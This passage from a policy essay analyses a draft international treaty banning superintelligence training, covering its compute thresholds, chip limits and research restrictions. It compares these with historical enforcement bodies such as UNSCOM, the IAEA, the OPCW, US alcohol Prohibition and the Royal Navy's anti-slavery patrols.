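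The limit of sixteen H100s for unmonitored clusters fits the draft's two thresholds for training. By the draft's estimate, a cluster of that size would take only 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, but about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Someone with such a cluster could therefore easily train a model without the required permit, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

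Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. They instead use compute as a proxy, which becomes less accurate as algorithms improve.

If research continued and the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, training a model with today's banned capability would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The compute needed would fall to the monitoring threshold after about 4.2 years, and developers could then train such a model without telling anyone.

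The chip limit fails sooner. After *t* years, 16/3ᵗ chips could produce in two years the capability that takes sixteen chips two years today. That number falls to one after about 2.5 years. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year instead of threefold, the monitoring threshold would fail after about 2.6 years and the chip limit after about 1.5. A fraction of a chip in the table means that a weaker chip would be enough.

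| Years of further research | FLOP for today's banned capability, threefold a year | H100s for a two-year run, threefold a year | FLOP for today's banned capability, sixfold a year | H100s for a two-year run, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |
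| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01 |

The threefold rate is an average of past progress from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite. The sixfold rate is an assumption, chosen to show how much the result depends on the speed of research. The true rate under a ban could be lower than either, since researchers test new algorithms on large clusters and the ban would take most of those away. It could also be higher if AI systems took over much of the research.

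Progress is also uneven. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If progress were steady, the enforcer would see its thresholds becoming obsolete and could adjust them, but a single breakthrough might make them obsolete before anyone noticed.

The enforcer could respond by lowering the thresholds. After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a ban that covered the same capability would start at 10²² FLOP, and monitoring at a hundredth of that would start at 10²⁰. One H100, which costs about $30,000 at 2025 prices, can do that much computing in a little over a day. A small business or a keen hobbyist could afford one. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone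 could monitor all of them, and say that doing so would not be morally desirable anyway. An AI ban with unrestricted research would therefore move towards the easy nukes scenario.

Existing models are a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The draft only prohibits further training of these copies above 10²³ FLOP and doesn't try to recall them.

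This works only if existing models are safe to run. If one of them could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, the enforcer would have to control what people use models for as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would need more invasive measures. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a ban adopted now might need more control over everyday use than the draft provides.

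### From chips to researchers

To keep its thresholds useful, the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, spread a training run over many small sites, and make AI chips, as well as research on more efficient chip designs. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

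Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Each would need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and handle accidental discoveries. To check on each other, the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they are employed, and place auditors inside some organisations. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

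Controlling chips makes it somewhat easier to control research. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique in the code would have evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. A new algorithm is also of limited use to people who can't test it on a large scale. But somebody could work out a good idea on paper or on a handful of chips, leaving nothing for an inspector to find.

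Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless officials released it, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler method, in which an international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

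These precedents show that governments can restrict research, but much less depended on nuclear secrecy. A leaked bomb design was of little use without fissile material, so secrecy was only a second line of defence. Under an AI ban, a leaked algorithm could reduce the number of chips a violator needs, so the controls on chips would themselves depend on the research restrictions.

### Whether it is still a narrow ban

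The ban would still cover a narrow subject. An official who can punish someone for publishing a training method can't use that power to set a tariff or choose a government. The draft would also leave alone most computing and even most AI research topics. The research restrictions do not by themselves amount to general coercive power.

However, research bans reach into parts of life that bans on objects mostly leave alone. An official who enforces a research ban has to ask what people have been thinking about, what they have taught and whom they have hired, whereas an inspector can seal a reactor without knowing anything about the engineer's opinions or reading. Enforcing a research ban takes detectives and prosecutors, and in some countries it would take new limits on free speech. The next government would inherit those powers.

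How much coercion the ban requires depends heavily on how many people must be monitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Monitoring them would resemble strict professional licensing or the vetting governments already impose on people with secret clearances. But they put attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000, employment at the relevant hardware companies at around a million, and the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. An agency that had to monitor that last group would effectively be a general police force.

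Whom the enforcer has to watch depends on how difficult the research is. If it takes rare skill and a huge computing cluster, watching the hundreds or thousands of experts who can do it may be enough. That scarcity makes the ban easier to enforce, but AI progress could end it. If AI systems can do much of the research, a person of modest ability could ask an existing model for help, and an enforcer who tracked only the experts would miss that person. The enforcer would then have to read what people ask their AI systems.

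The technical body could also revise the categories of restricted research, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. The draft leaves room to restrict work on AI modelled on the brain, or on other approaches outside machine learning, if that work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because violators could switch to methods that a fixed list left out. But it lets officials decide which questions scientists may study, and the people subject to those decisions wouldn't vote on them.

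The research ban therefore imposes a heavy burden on a small group to avoid monitoring everyone's computers later. That is a strong argument for the research ban if the training ban has to last for decades. Someone willing to accept a few years of chip restrictions can avoid most of the trade-off, since the thresholds would keep some of their value for a year or two even at the threefold rate. But Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last much longer.

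### The enforcer as a danger

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, disputes Bostrom's remark that the drawbacks of more governance are already well known. Hanson argues that if Bostrom looks for unnoticed advantages of governance, somebody should also look for unnoticed disadvantages. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and doubts that people can sensibly weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against equally extreme ones that favour less.

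Hanson also says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that heavy weapons kill more people but need large support teams, and that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. This is a good reason to doubt that easy nukes are coming. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns inventions nobody has made yet, because one such invention could break a trend that had held for centuries.

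Other critics argue that a powerful global state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have carried out many of history's worst mass killings, often against their own people. A state responsible for preventing every dangerous invention would have to stay in power to do so, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, keep the most destructive weapons for itself and hold back any technology that might strengthen its opponents. It might also neglect the task. Governments today could solve many smaller problems, such as domestic pollution, but often subsidise the polluters instead.

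In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may create the people it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. The effect may also matter less than it seems. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people a future weapon would require. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk only modestly.

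The usual reply to these critics is that Bostrom's claim is conditional. He describes what it would take to stabilise the world if some invention made devastation the default, and says the strength of the reason to do it is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He also concedes much of what the critics say. He calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", because a bad regime that captured it might never allow an alternative.

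Bostrom's reply works against anyone who accuses him of advocating the Panopticon, but less well against the claim that a global state would fail to make the world safer even if the hypothesis were true. He says that effective global governance would make a nuclear first-strike problem "trivial" to solve, since the authority would simply prohibit the dangerous use. Calling the governance "effective" assumes that the authority wants to solve the problem and will go on wanting to. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before a surveillance system operates, but leaves open how likely they are to succeed.

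How strongly these criticisms apply to a single prohibition depends on its choke point. An enforcer that has to watch 700 nuclear sites may still need an army to deal with a rebellious government, but it needs too little power over ordinary people to become the state the critics describe. One that has to watch everyone's computer would already have most of that state's power. The AI draft starts much nearer to the nuclear case and relies on its research restrictions to stay there. If those restrictions began to fail, officials would have an honest argument, not just a pretext, for watching more people.

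## Whether inspection and intelligence stay with their purpose

An enforcer that watches only a few hundred sites still learns a lot about the countries it visits. An inspector who searches an air base for hidden warheads also sees how many aircraft can fly and where the guards stand. If the conversion and use steps both hold, somebody will use this knowledge for other purposes. International inspectors have worked since the 1950s, so we can check both steps against the historical record.

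### What inspectors see besides violations

Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking it or by arming too. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough at catching cheating to deter the first state. It must also not reveal so much about the first state's defences that the second would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

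An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a government would gain 40 points by cheating undetected and lose 60 if the other side caught it. It would then have no reason to cheat once the chance of detection reached 40 per cent. The other government values the agreement at 50 points. Its own spies would catch a cheat 20 per cent of the time, and attacking with the information they provide would be worth 30 points. If inspections add 5 points to the value of an attack for every further 10 percentage points of detection, attacking becomes as attractive as the agreement at 60 per cent, so any level of detection from 40 to 60 per cent would suit both governments. But if the inspectors have to enter military bases, and every 10 percentage points adds 15 points, attacking becomes as attractive as the agreement at about 33 per cent. That is below the 40 per cent needed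 to deter cheating, so inspections good enough to deter it would be too dangerous for the first government to allow.

In the model, the temptation to cheat never rules out an agreement by itself. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the state could safely admit as many as the other side wanted. Conversion therefore does harm earlier than the four-step argument suggests, because governments that share critics' fear of what an enforcer will do with its knowledge once a ban is in force may reject the ban.

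Inspections reveal less about a state's other secrets when the banned activity takes place away from them. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into weapons might take them to any military base, because the work is quick, needs little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but left out the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

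Their historical evidence begins between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty objected in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

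During the Cold War, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. Defenders of limited authority can cite the sensor as a strong example of a tool that can't be turned to other purposes.

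The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is the rivals' total spending, not the amount they would have saved if inspections had been safe. Officials who oppose inspections on grounds of secrecy may also have other motives. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

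Governments can try to avoid the trade-off by appointing a third party to inspect for everyone and report only whether a state has complied. The UN tried something like this in Iraq.

### The UN commission in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq obeyed, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Both bodies could go anywhere at any time, and could see any document or question any person they judged necessary. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), a panel that reviewed their work credited UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. The commission had also supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions.

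UNSCOM had great legal power but few people of its own. National governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries, according to the plan for its successor (United Nations 2000). It also needed help with intelligence, because Iraq was good at hiding things. It learned the full extent of the biological weapons programme only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial radio equipment that picked up the coded messages of Saddam's innermost security forces. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which helped them learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. But the security office that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, so anything the inspectors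 learned about the concealment was also useful to the Iraqis whom the American government was covertly helping to overthrow him.

When newspapers disclosed the operation in January 1999, American officials described the extra intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons. According to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, they denied having worked with the commission to bring Saddam down. Confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told a different story to Gellman (1999), a Washington Post journalist. They said Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime. Annan himself reportedly told his staff that he knew nothing of the alleged activities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*

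In March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which the Americans had concealed from the commission's leaders. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and they put some of the stations near important military communication links. An UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

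American officials said they had judged the risk of discrediting international arms control worth taking. They wanted their own access because a multinational body might change how it worked. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Gellman's sources were anonymous, but the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA all declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff had also noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over.

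Other claims are harder to assess. In the Los Angeles Times' *Spies' Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002), former inspectors said that undercover American agents planted a device in Baghdad in 1998 that sent intercepted calls, hidden among UN data, to the US National Security Agency. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said that an inspection team that included nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted that he didn't offer proof of all his claims.

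Even without Ritter's account, UNSCOM's history strongly supports the conversion step. Cameras meant for weapons factories gave cover for spying on an army, and the search for hidden weapons led to the bodyguards of a head of state. But the use step needs a correction. A member government that supplied the technicians, not UNSCOM's leadership, turned the equipment to other ends, and it deceived UNSCOM's leaders in at least one operation. Waltz's fear that states will compete to control a central agency fits this case better than the fear that the agency's own officials will become tyrants.

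### After the disclosures

The inspectors had left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the later disclosures didn't end the inspections. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. According to *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999), one of the main targets that night was a building where Saddam slept. The Iraqi government didn't need proof that inspectors had helped choose the target to conclude that their return would be dangerous.

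The disclosures did make it harder to revive the commission. Russia was calling for its abolition (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*), and two thirds of its professional staff had left by April 2000. In December 1999 the Security Council voted eleven to none to replace it with a new body, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (Disarmament Diplomacy, *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution*, 1999). Inspectors didn't return to Iraq until late 2002.

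Coe and Vaynman argue that this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but obstructed visits to palaces and security offices because it feared for Saddam's safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured after the invasion, support this account of Iraq's motives. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the war would have been avoided if inspections had been safe for the regime. That is less certain, because the American campaign to overthrow Saddam, which made inspections dangerous for him, also suggests that Washington wanted more than disarmament.

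To repair the design, a 1999 UN panel recommended that governments should give intelligence to inspectors but get none back, and that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions. The plan for UNMOVIC made most staff UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Intelligence would come in through the executive chairman or one small office, and staff would see only the data they needed.

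These rules address what went wrong fairly precisely, but they leave gaps. UNMOVIC could tell governments what information it would find useful, and a well-informed government can learn a lot from such a request. The rules also depend on the staff's loyalty. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the hidden antennas so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere. Duelfer, who didn't answer Gellman's calls, was also a member of the panel that recommended the new safeguards.

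### Inspectorates with narrower records

The IAEA worked in Iraq alongside UNSCOM and attracted much less suspicion. It tends to recruit its own inspectors, and it dealt with nuclear materials, which are easier to account for than germs. By early 1994 it had removed all known weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq, and the Arms Control Association says its inspectors gained a relatively complete picture of the nuclear programme.

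Iraq had also embarrassed the agency by building much of that programme while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. In response, the agency's members drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that choose to accept it must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium long after somebody has cleaned a room.

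These powers are much more intrusive than the old ones, but they all concern nuclear activity. An inspector who finds nerve gas has no mandate to investigate it, and thirty years of new techniques haven't led the agency to police other weapons. This is partly because governments keep some control over visits. They can refuse individual inspectors and cover equipment unrelated to the question under investigation.

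The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has changed more. Its inspectors check that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons, and during the Syrian civil war they also investigated reported attacks. At first they could establish only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon. A separate investigation run jointly with the UN named those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify perpetrators in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks.

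Russia argued that the change went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's authority. The OPCW still dealt only with chemical weapons, but it had moved from describing an attack to accusing a government. That is a much greater power, because a finding about who dropped a bomb can support a prosecution or a military strike. A charter that confines an inspectorate to one subject doesn't stop its members from extending its role within that subject, and a two-thirds majority can do so against the wishes of the country the inspectorate is likely to accuse.

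A third body has found a different use for its equipment. The organisation that monitors the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has about 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The treaty hasn't entered into force, but the stations are running, and they detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. Instruments that can detect a buried explosion can also detect earthquakes, and after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the treaty's signatories agreed to let tsunami warning centres use the data.

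This is plainly conversion, and nobody minds it, because the signatories approved the new use openly and a tsunami warning gives no country power over another. The tsunami data show that the nature of a second use matters much more than its existence, though critics of enforcement bodies sometimes treat any second use as the start of a slide towards general power.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

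The IAEA's reputation for staying within its task has come under attack since 2025. On 12 June that year, its Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iranian media had just published documents that Tehran said it had taken from Israel. According to Euronews (2025), the Iranian media claimed the documents showed that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had been cooperating with Israel since 2016 to discredit Iran's nuclear programme.

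The first documents didn't prove this. They included an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, and an email about a panel discussion at an American university. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in them. JNS was republishing an Israeli newspaper, which isn't a neutral source, but the dates support its conclusion. Grossi became director general of the IAEA only in December 2019, so an earlier request to meet him doesn't show that he passed on inspection data.

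Grossi answered, according to JNS, that the stolen material probably concerned Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, which the agency inspects. He also said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late. It said his earlier report had given Western governments the grounds for the board's resolution, which Israel then used as a pretext for war (TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*).

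The second accusation doesn't require secret contact. An inspectorate exists to tell its members who is breaking the rules, and any member can cite its findings as a reason to attack. That doesn't mean the findings caused Israel's attack on Iran, since Israel had been collecting its own intelligence on Iran for decades. Confidentiality rules couldn't stop members from using findings this way, because the agency would have to stop reporting violations to prevent it.

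Iran has continued to make both accusations. In March 2026 its mission in Vienna objected when Grossi spoke publicly about an underground enrichment site at Isfahan that his inspectors hadn't visited, and warned against unauthorised disclosure of inspection information (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*). In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again said that Grossi was passing information to the country's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). No published evidence establishes that Israel obtained inspection data from the IAEA, but it would be very hard for the agency to prove that Israel didn't.

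Iran has meanwhile restricted access, as Iraq did. In June 2026 its deputy foreign minister denied Grossi's statement that inspectors would visit the bombed sites and said they could do so only after sanctions were lifted, according to Haberler's *İran'dan UAEA'nın nükleer tesis denetimi açıklamasına yalanlama* (2026). The link to sanctions suggests that Iran is also using access to bargain. An accusation of spying is useful both to a government with something to hide and to one that is afraid, and outsiders may not be able to tell which they are dealing with, as they failed to do with Saddam.

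### Employers, sources and raw data

The four bodies differ in ways that help to explain their records.

| Body | Who employs the staff | Where outside intelligence comes from | Who sees the raw data | Known use beyond the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Mostly national governments, which lent them | A few governments, chiefly the United States | Inspectors and some governments' analysts | American spying on Iraq's army and leadership |
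| IAEA | The agency | Member governments | Agency staff, while members receive reports | None proven, though governments cite its reports to justify their actions |
| OPCW | The organisation | Member governments | Its staff, while members receive reports | Naming perpetrators, after a vote |
| Test-ban network | Host countries operate most stations | It relies on its own instruments | All signatories | Tsunami warnings, by agreement |

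Who employs the inspection staff seems to matter most when the misuse is covert. The technicians who hid antennas in UNSCOM's relays worked for the American government, which could easily assign them to spy as well. An inspector whose salary and career depend on the inspection agency has less reason to accept such an assignment. Independent employment doesn't stop outsiders from stealing the agency's information, though. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers, whom it accused of trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters.

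Outside intelligence is harder to do without, because an inspectorate that accepts none may miss hidden sites. In 2018 Israel stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents and shared material from it with the IAEA, whose inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran hadn't declared. But a government that supplies accurate leads can still influence which country the inspectors pursue, even if it never sees their data. The agency inspects only a few sites in Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rules that let inspectors receive intelligence but not share their own data don't correct this imbalance, though inspectors can reduce it by checking leads from several rival governments against their own samples and satellite images.

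Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both receive all the raw data, so neither could use the inspectorate to spy on the other without giving its rival the same chance. Countries outside the council would have less protection, since a visit to a data centre in Brazil or India would give information to both the American and Chinese intelligence services.

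The test-ban network shares its data with every signatory, which largely removes the suspicion that one of them is getting secret access. It can do this safely because a record of vibrations can show that a bomb has gone off without showing how to attack those responsible. Sharing the floor plan of an underground centrifuge hall, or the location and power supply of every large data centre, would show each member what to attack. An inspectorate that holds such information has to keep it secret, so the countries it inspects have to trust its staff.

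## Whether force used for one ban serves other ends

An inspectorate can keep its files away from governments that would misuse them. Force is harder to confine to one purpose, because a bomber that can destroy an enrichment plant can also destroy a parliament. It therefore seems easier to show that force can be converted to other ends than to show the same for inspection. It is less clear how useful a force built for one purpose is for another, and the American political scientists Robert Art and David Baldwin disagreed about this for years.

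### Is force like money?

A good is fungible if one unit can replace another, as with banknotes of the same value. Political scientists ask whether power is fungible too, so that a government could use its army to get a better trade deal as well as to win a battle. *Power analysis encyclopedia entries* (2010) explains why this matters to realists, who see world politics as a competition for power. If military, economic and diplomatic resources are interchangeable, realists can add them up and compare states by their total power. Otherwise the total means little, and theories about the balance of power lose much of their basis.

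Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* argues that power resources are much less interchangeable than money. On his account, a claim that someone has power must specify who can get whom to do what. For example, aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968.

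Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military power is versatile and described two ways it affects other issues. One is spill-over, as when American protection of Western Europe and Japan during the Cold War made it easier for those countries to open their economies to each other. The other is linkage, where a government deliberately ties protection to something else it wants. After oil prices rose in 1973, the United States offered Saudi Arabia military support, and the Saudis put much of their oil income into American government debt.

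Baldwin answered with *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. They differ largely in degree, since Art doesn't claim that force is as versatile as money, and Baldwin doesn't claim that it is useless outside war.

If Baldwin is right, an enforcer that could defeat any army might still be unable to make a hostile population pay taxes, so its power would be less general than it seems. Art's view suggests that the enforcer may not need to fight, because governments that fear it or depend on its protection will make concessions on subjects outside its charter. Both scholars ask whether force succeeds at other ends, but the use step requires only that somebody tries, and a failed attempt to replace a government can kill as many people as a successful one.

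For each of the following historical cases, we need to know who held the powers used to enforce a ban, what those powers were first for, what else they were used for, and what stopped or failed to stop their wider use.

### Alcohol in the United States

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. It let Congress and the states enforce the ban. This is about as close to a single prohibition as any national government has come. The Treasury hired a new corps of Prohibition agents, who never numbered more than about 3,000 in a country of over 100 million people.

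The agents were few, but the courts gave them broad powers. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to believe it carried liquor. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), it upheld the conviction of a Seattle bootlegger after agents had tapped his organisation's telephones for months without a warrant. The reasoning in these cases was not limited to alcohol, so later police forces could use the same powers against other crimes.

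The repeal of Prohibition in December 1933 didn't undo these rulings. Police still rely on *Carroll* when they search cars for drugs. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, and the Supreme Court held in 1937 that the restriction covered federal agents. President Roosevelt nevertheless authorised taps on suspected spies and subversives in 1940, and the Court didn't overrule *Olmstead* until 1967.

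The historian Lisa McGirr makes the strongest case that Prohibition permanently changed the American state. In *The War on Alcohol* (2015), she argues that it accustomed Americans to the federal government fighting crime, and that the later war on drugs took over its methods and some of its staff. Harry Anslinger, who ran the Federal Bureau of Narcotics from 1930 to 1962, had been a senior Prohibition official. The unit that enforced the liquor taxes after repeal also began enforcing federal gun laws in the 1940s and eventually became the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms.

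McGirr also shows that enforcement fell hardest on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor. In southern Illinois in 1923 and 1924, members of the Ku Klux Klan raided the homes of Catholic immigrants in search of wine, and federal officers deputised hundreds of Klansmen for some of the raids. The Klan mainly objected to these families' religion and origins, but the ban gave its members a legal reason to force their way into the homes.

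There are good objections to treating Prohibition as the main source of federal police power. Congress had passed a national narcotics law in 1914, and opium treaties were already pushing governments towards stricter controls, so a federal drug police would probably have developed without Prohibition. Congress never gave the Prohibition agents enough money to enforce the law across the country, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. The New Deal and the Second World War enlarged the federal government far more than Prohibition did. McGirr's evidence is stronger for particular powers and careers that passed from one ban to another than for the growth of the state as a whole.

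Prohibition in the United States provides evidence of both conversion and use, on a modest scale. It also shows that the powers used to enforce a ban can outlast it. Repeal required a constitutional amendment, approved by two thirds of Congress and by conventions in three quarters of the states, but it removed only the rule about alcohol. The precedents and many of the officials stayed because they had other uses by then.

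### Warships against the slave trade

Britain banned its subjects from trading in slaves in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries from doing so. The Royal Navy's patrols off West Africa captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. One dominant state did the enforcing because there was no international force and, at first, no common rule.

British officials soon found that they lacked the legal means to suppress the slave trade at sea, because in peacetime a warship had no right to stop another country's merchant ships. When a British ship seized a French slaver, the *Louis*, the admiralty judge Sir William Scott ruled in 1817 that the seizure was unlawful, however bad the trade was. He thought that Britain couldn't free Africans by overriding the independence of other states. The government therefore negotiated treaties that allowed each side's navy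 to search the other's ships, and set up courts with judges from both countries to decide whether a captured ship was a slaver.

The courts that enforced the ban on the slave trade are one of the best examples of a narrow institution. According to the legal scholar Jenny Martinez, they heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people. They could condemn a ship but not punish its crew, whom their own governments had to try. No government found any other use for the courts, and they closed when the slave trade ended.

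Other governments feared that Britain would use the right of search for more than stopping the slave trade. Britain had the largest navy and merchant fleet, and its captains had recently taken sailors off American ships and forced them into British service. John Quincy Adams, then US secretary of state, told the British minister that letting foreign officers search American ships in peacetime would be a greater evil than the slave trade. The United States refused a treaty on mutual search until 1862, so slavers from several countries flew the American flag. As with arms inspections, this fear weakened the ban long before anyone could show that the British had abused the search power.

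The British navy also used force on land for ends beyond suppressing the slave trade. Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, was one of the trade's main ports. In December 1851 British warships bombarded it, drove out its ruler, Kosoko, and installed his rival Akitoye, who had promised to stop selling slaves. Akitoye's treaty with Britain banned the trade, but it also opened Lagos to foreign merchants and protected missionaries.

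Ten years later, with a British warship in the lagoon, Akitoye's son Dosunmu signed the town over to Britain. By then slave exports from Lagos had almost ended. The foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, said that taking the town would help to suppress the slave trade, support lawful commerce and check the neighbouring kingdom of Dahomey. The economic historian A. G. Hopkins has argued that trade mattered most, because British merchants in the growing palm oil business wanted a government that would protect their property and enforce debts owed to them. Kristin Mann, in *Slavery and the Birth of an African City* (2007), shows that British officials in the new colony at first did little to end slavery there, partly because they feared disrupting the economy.

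Britain later used Lagos as a base to take much of the surrounding country. The campaign against slavery contributed to this by putting the warships and a resident consul at Lagos, and by making annexation look like law enforcement. It does not fully explain the expansion, since European powers that had no such campaign were also taking African territory.

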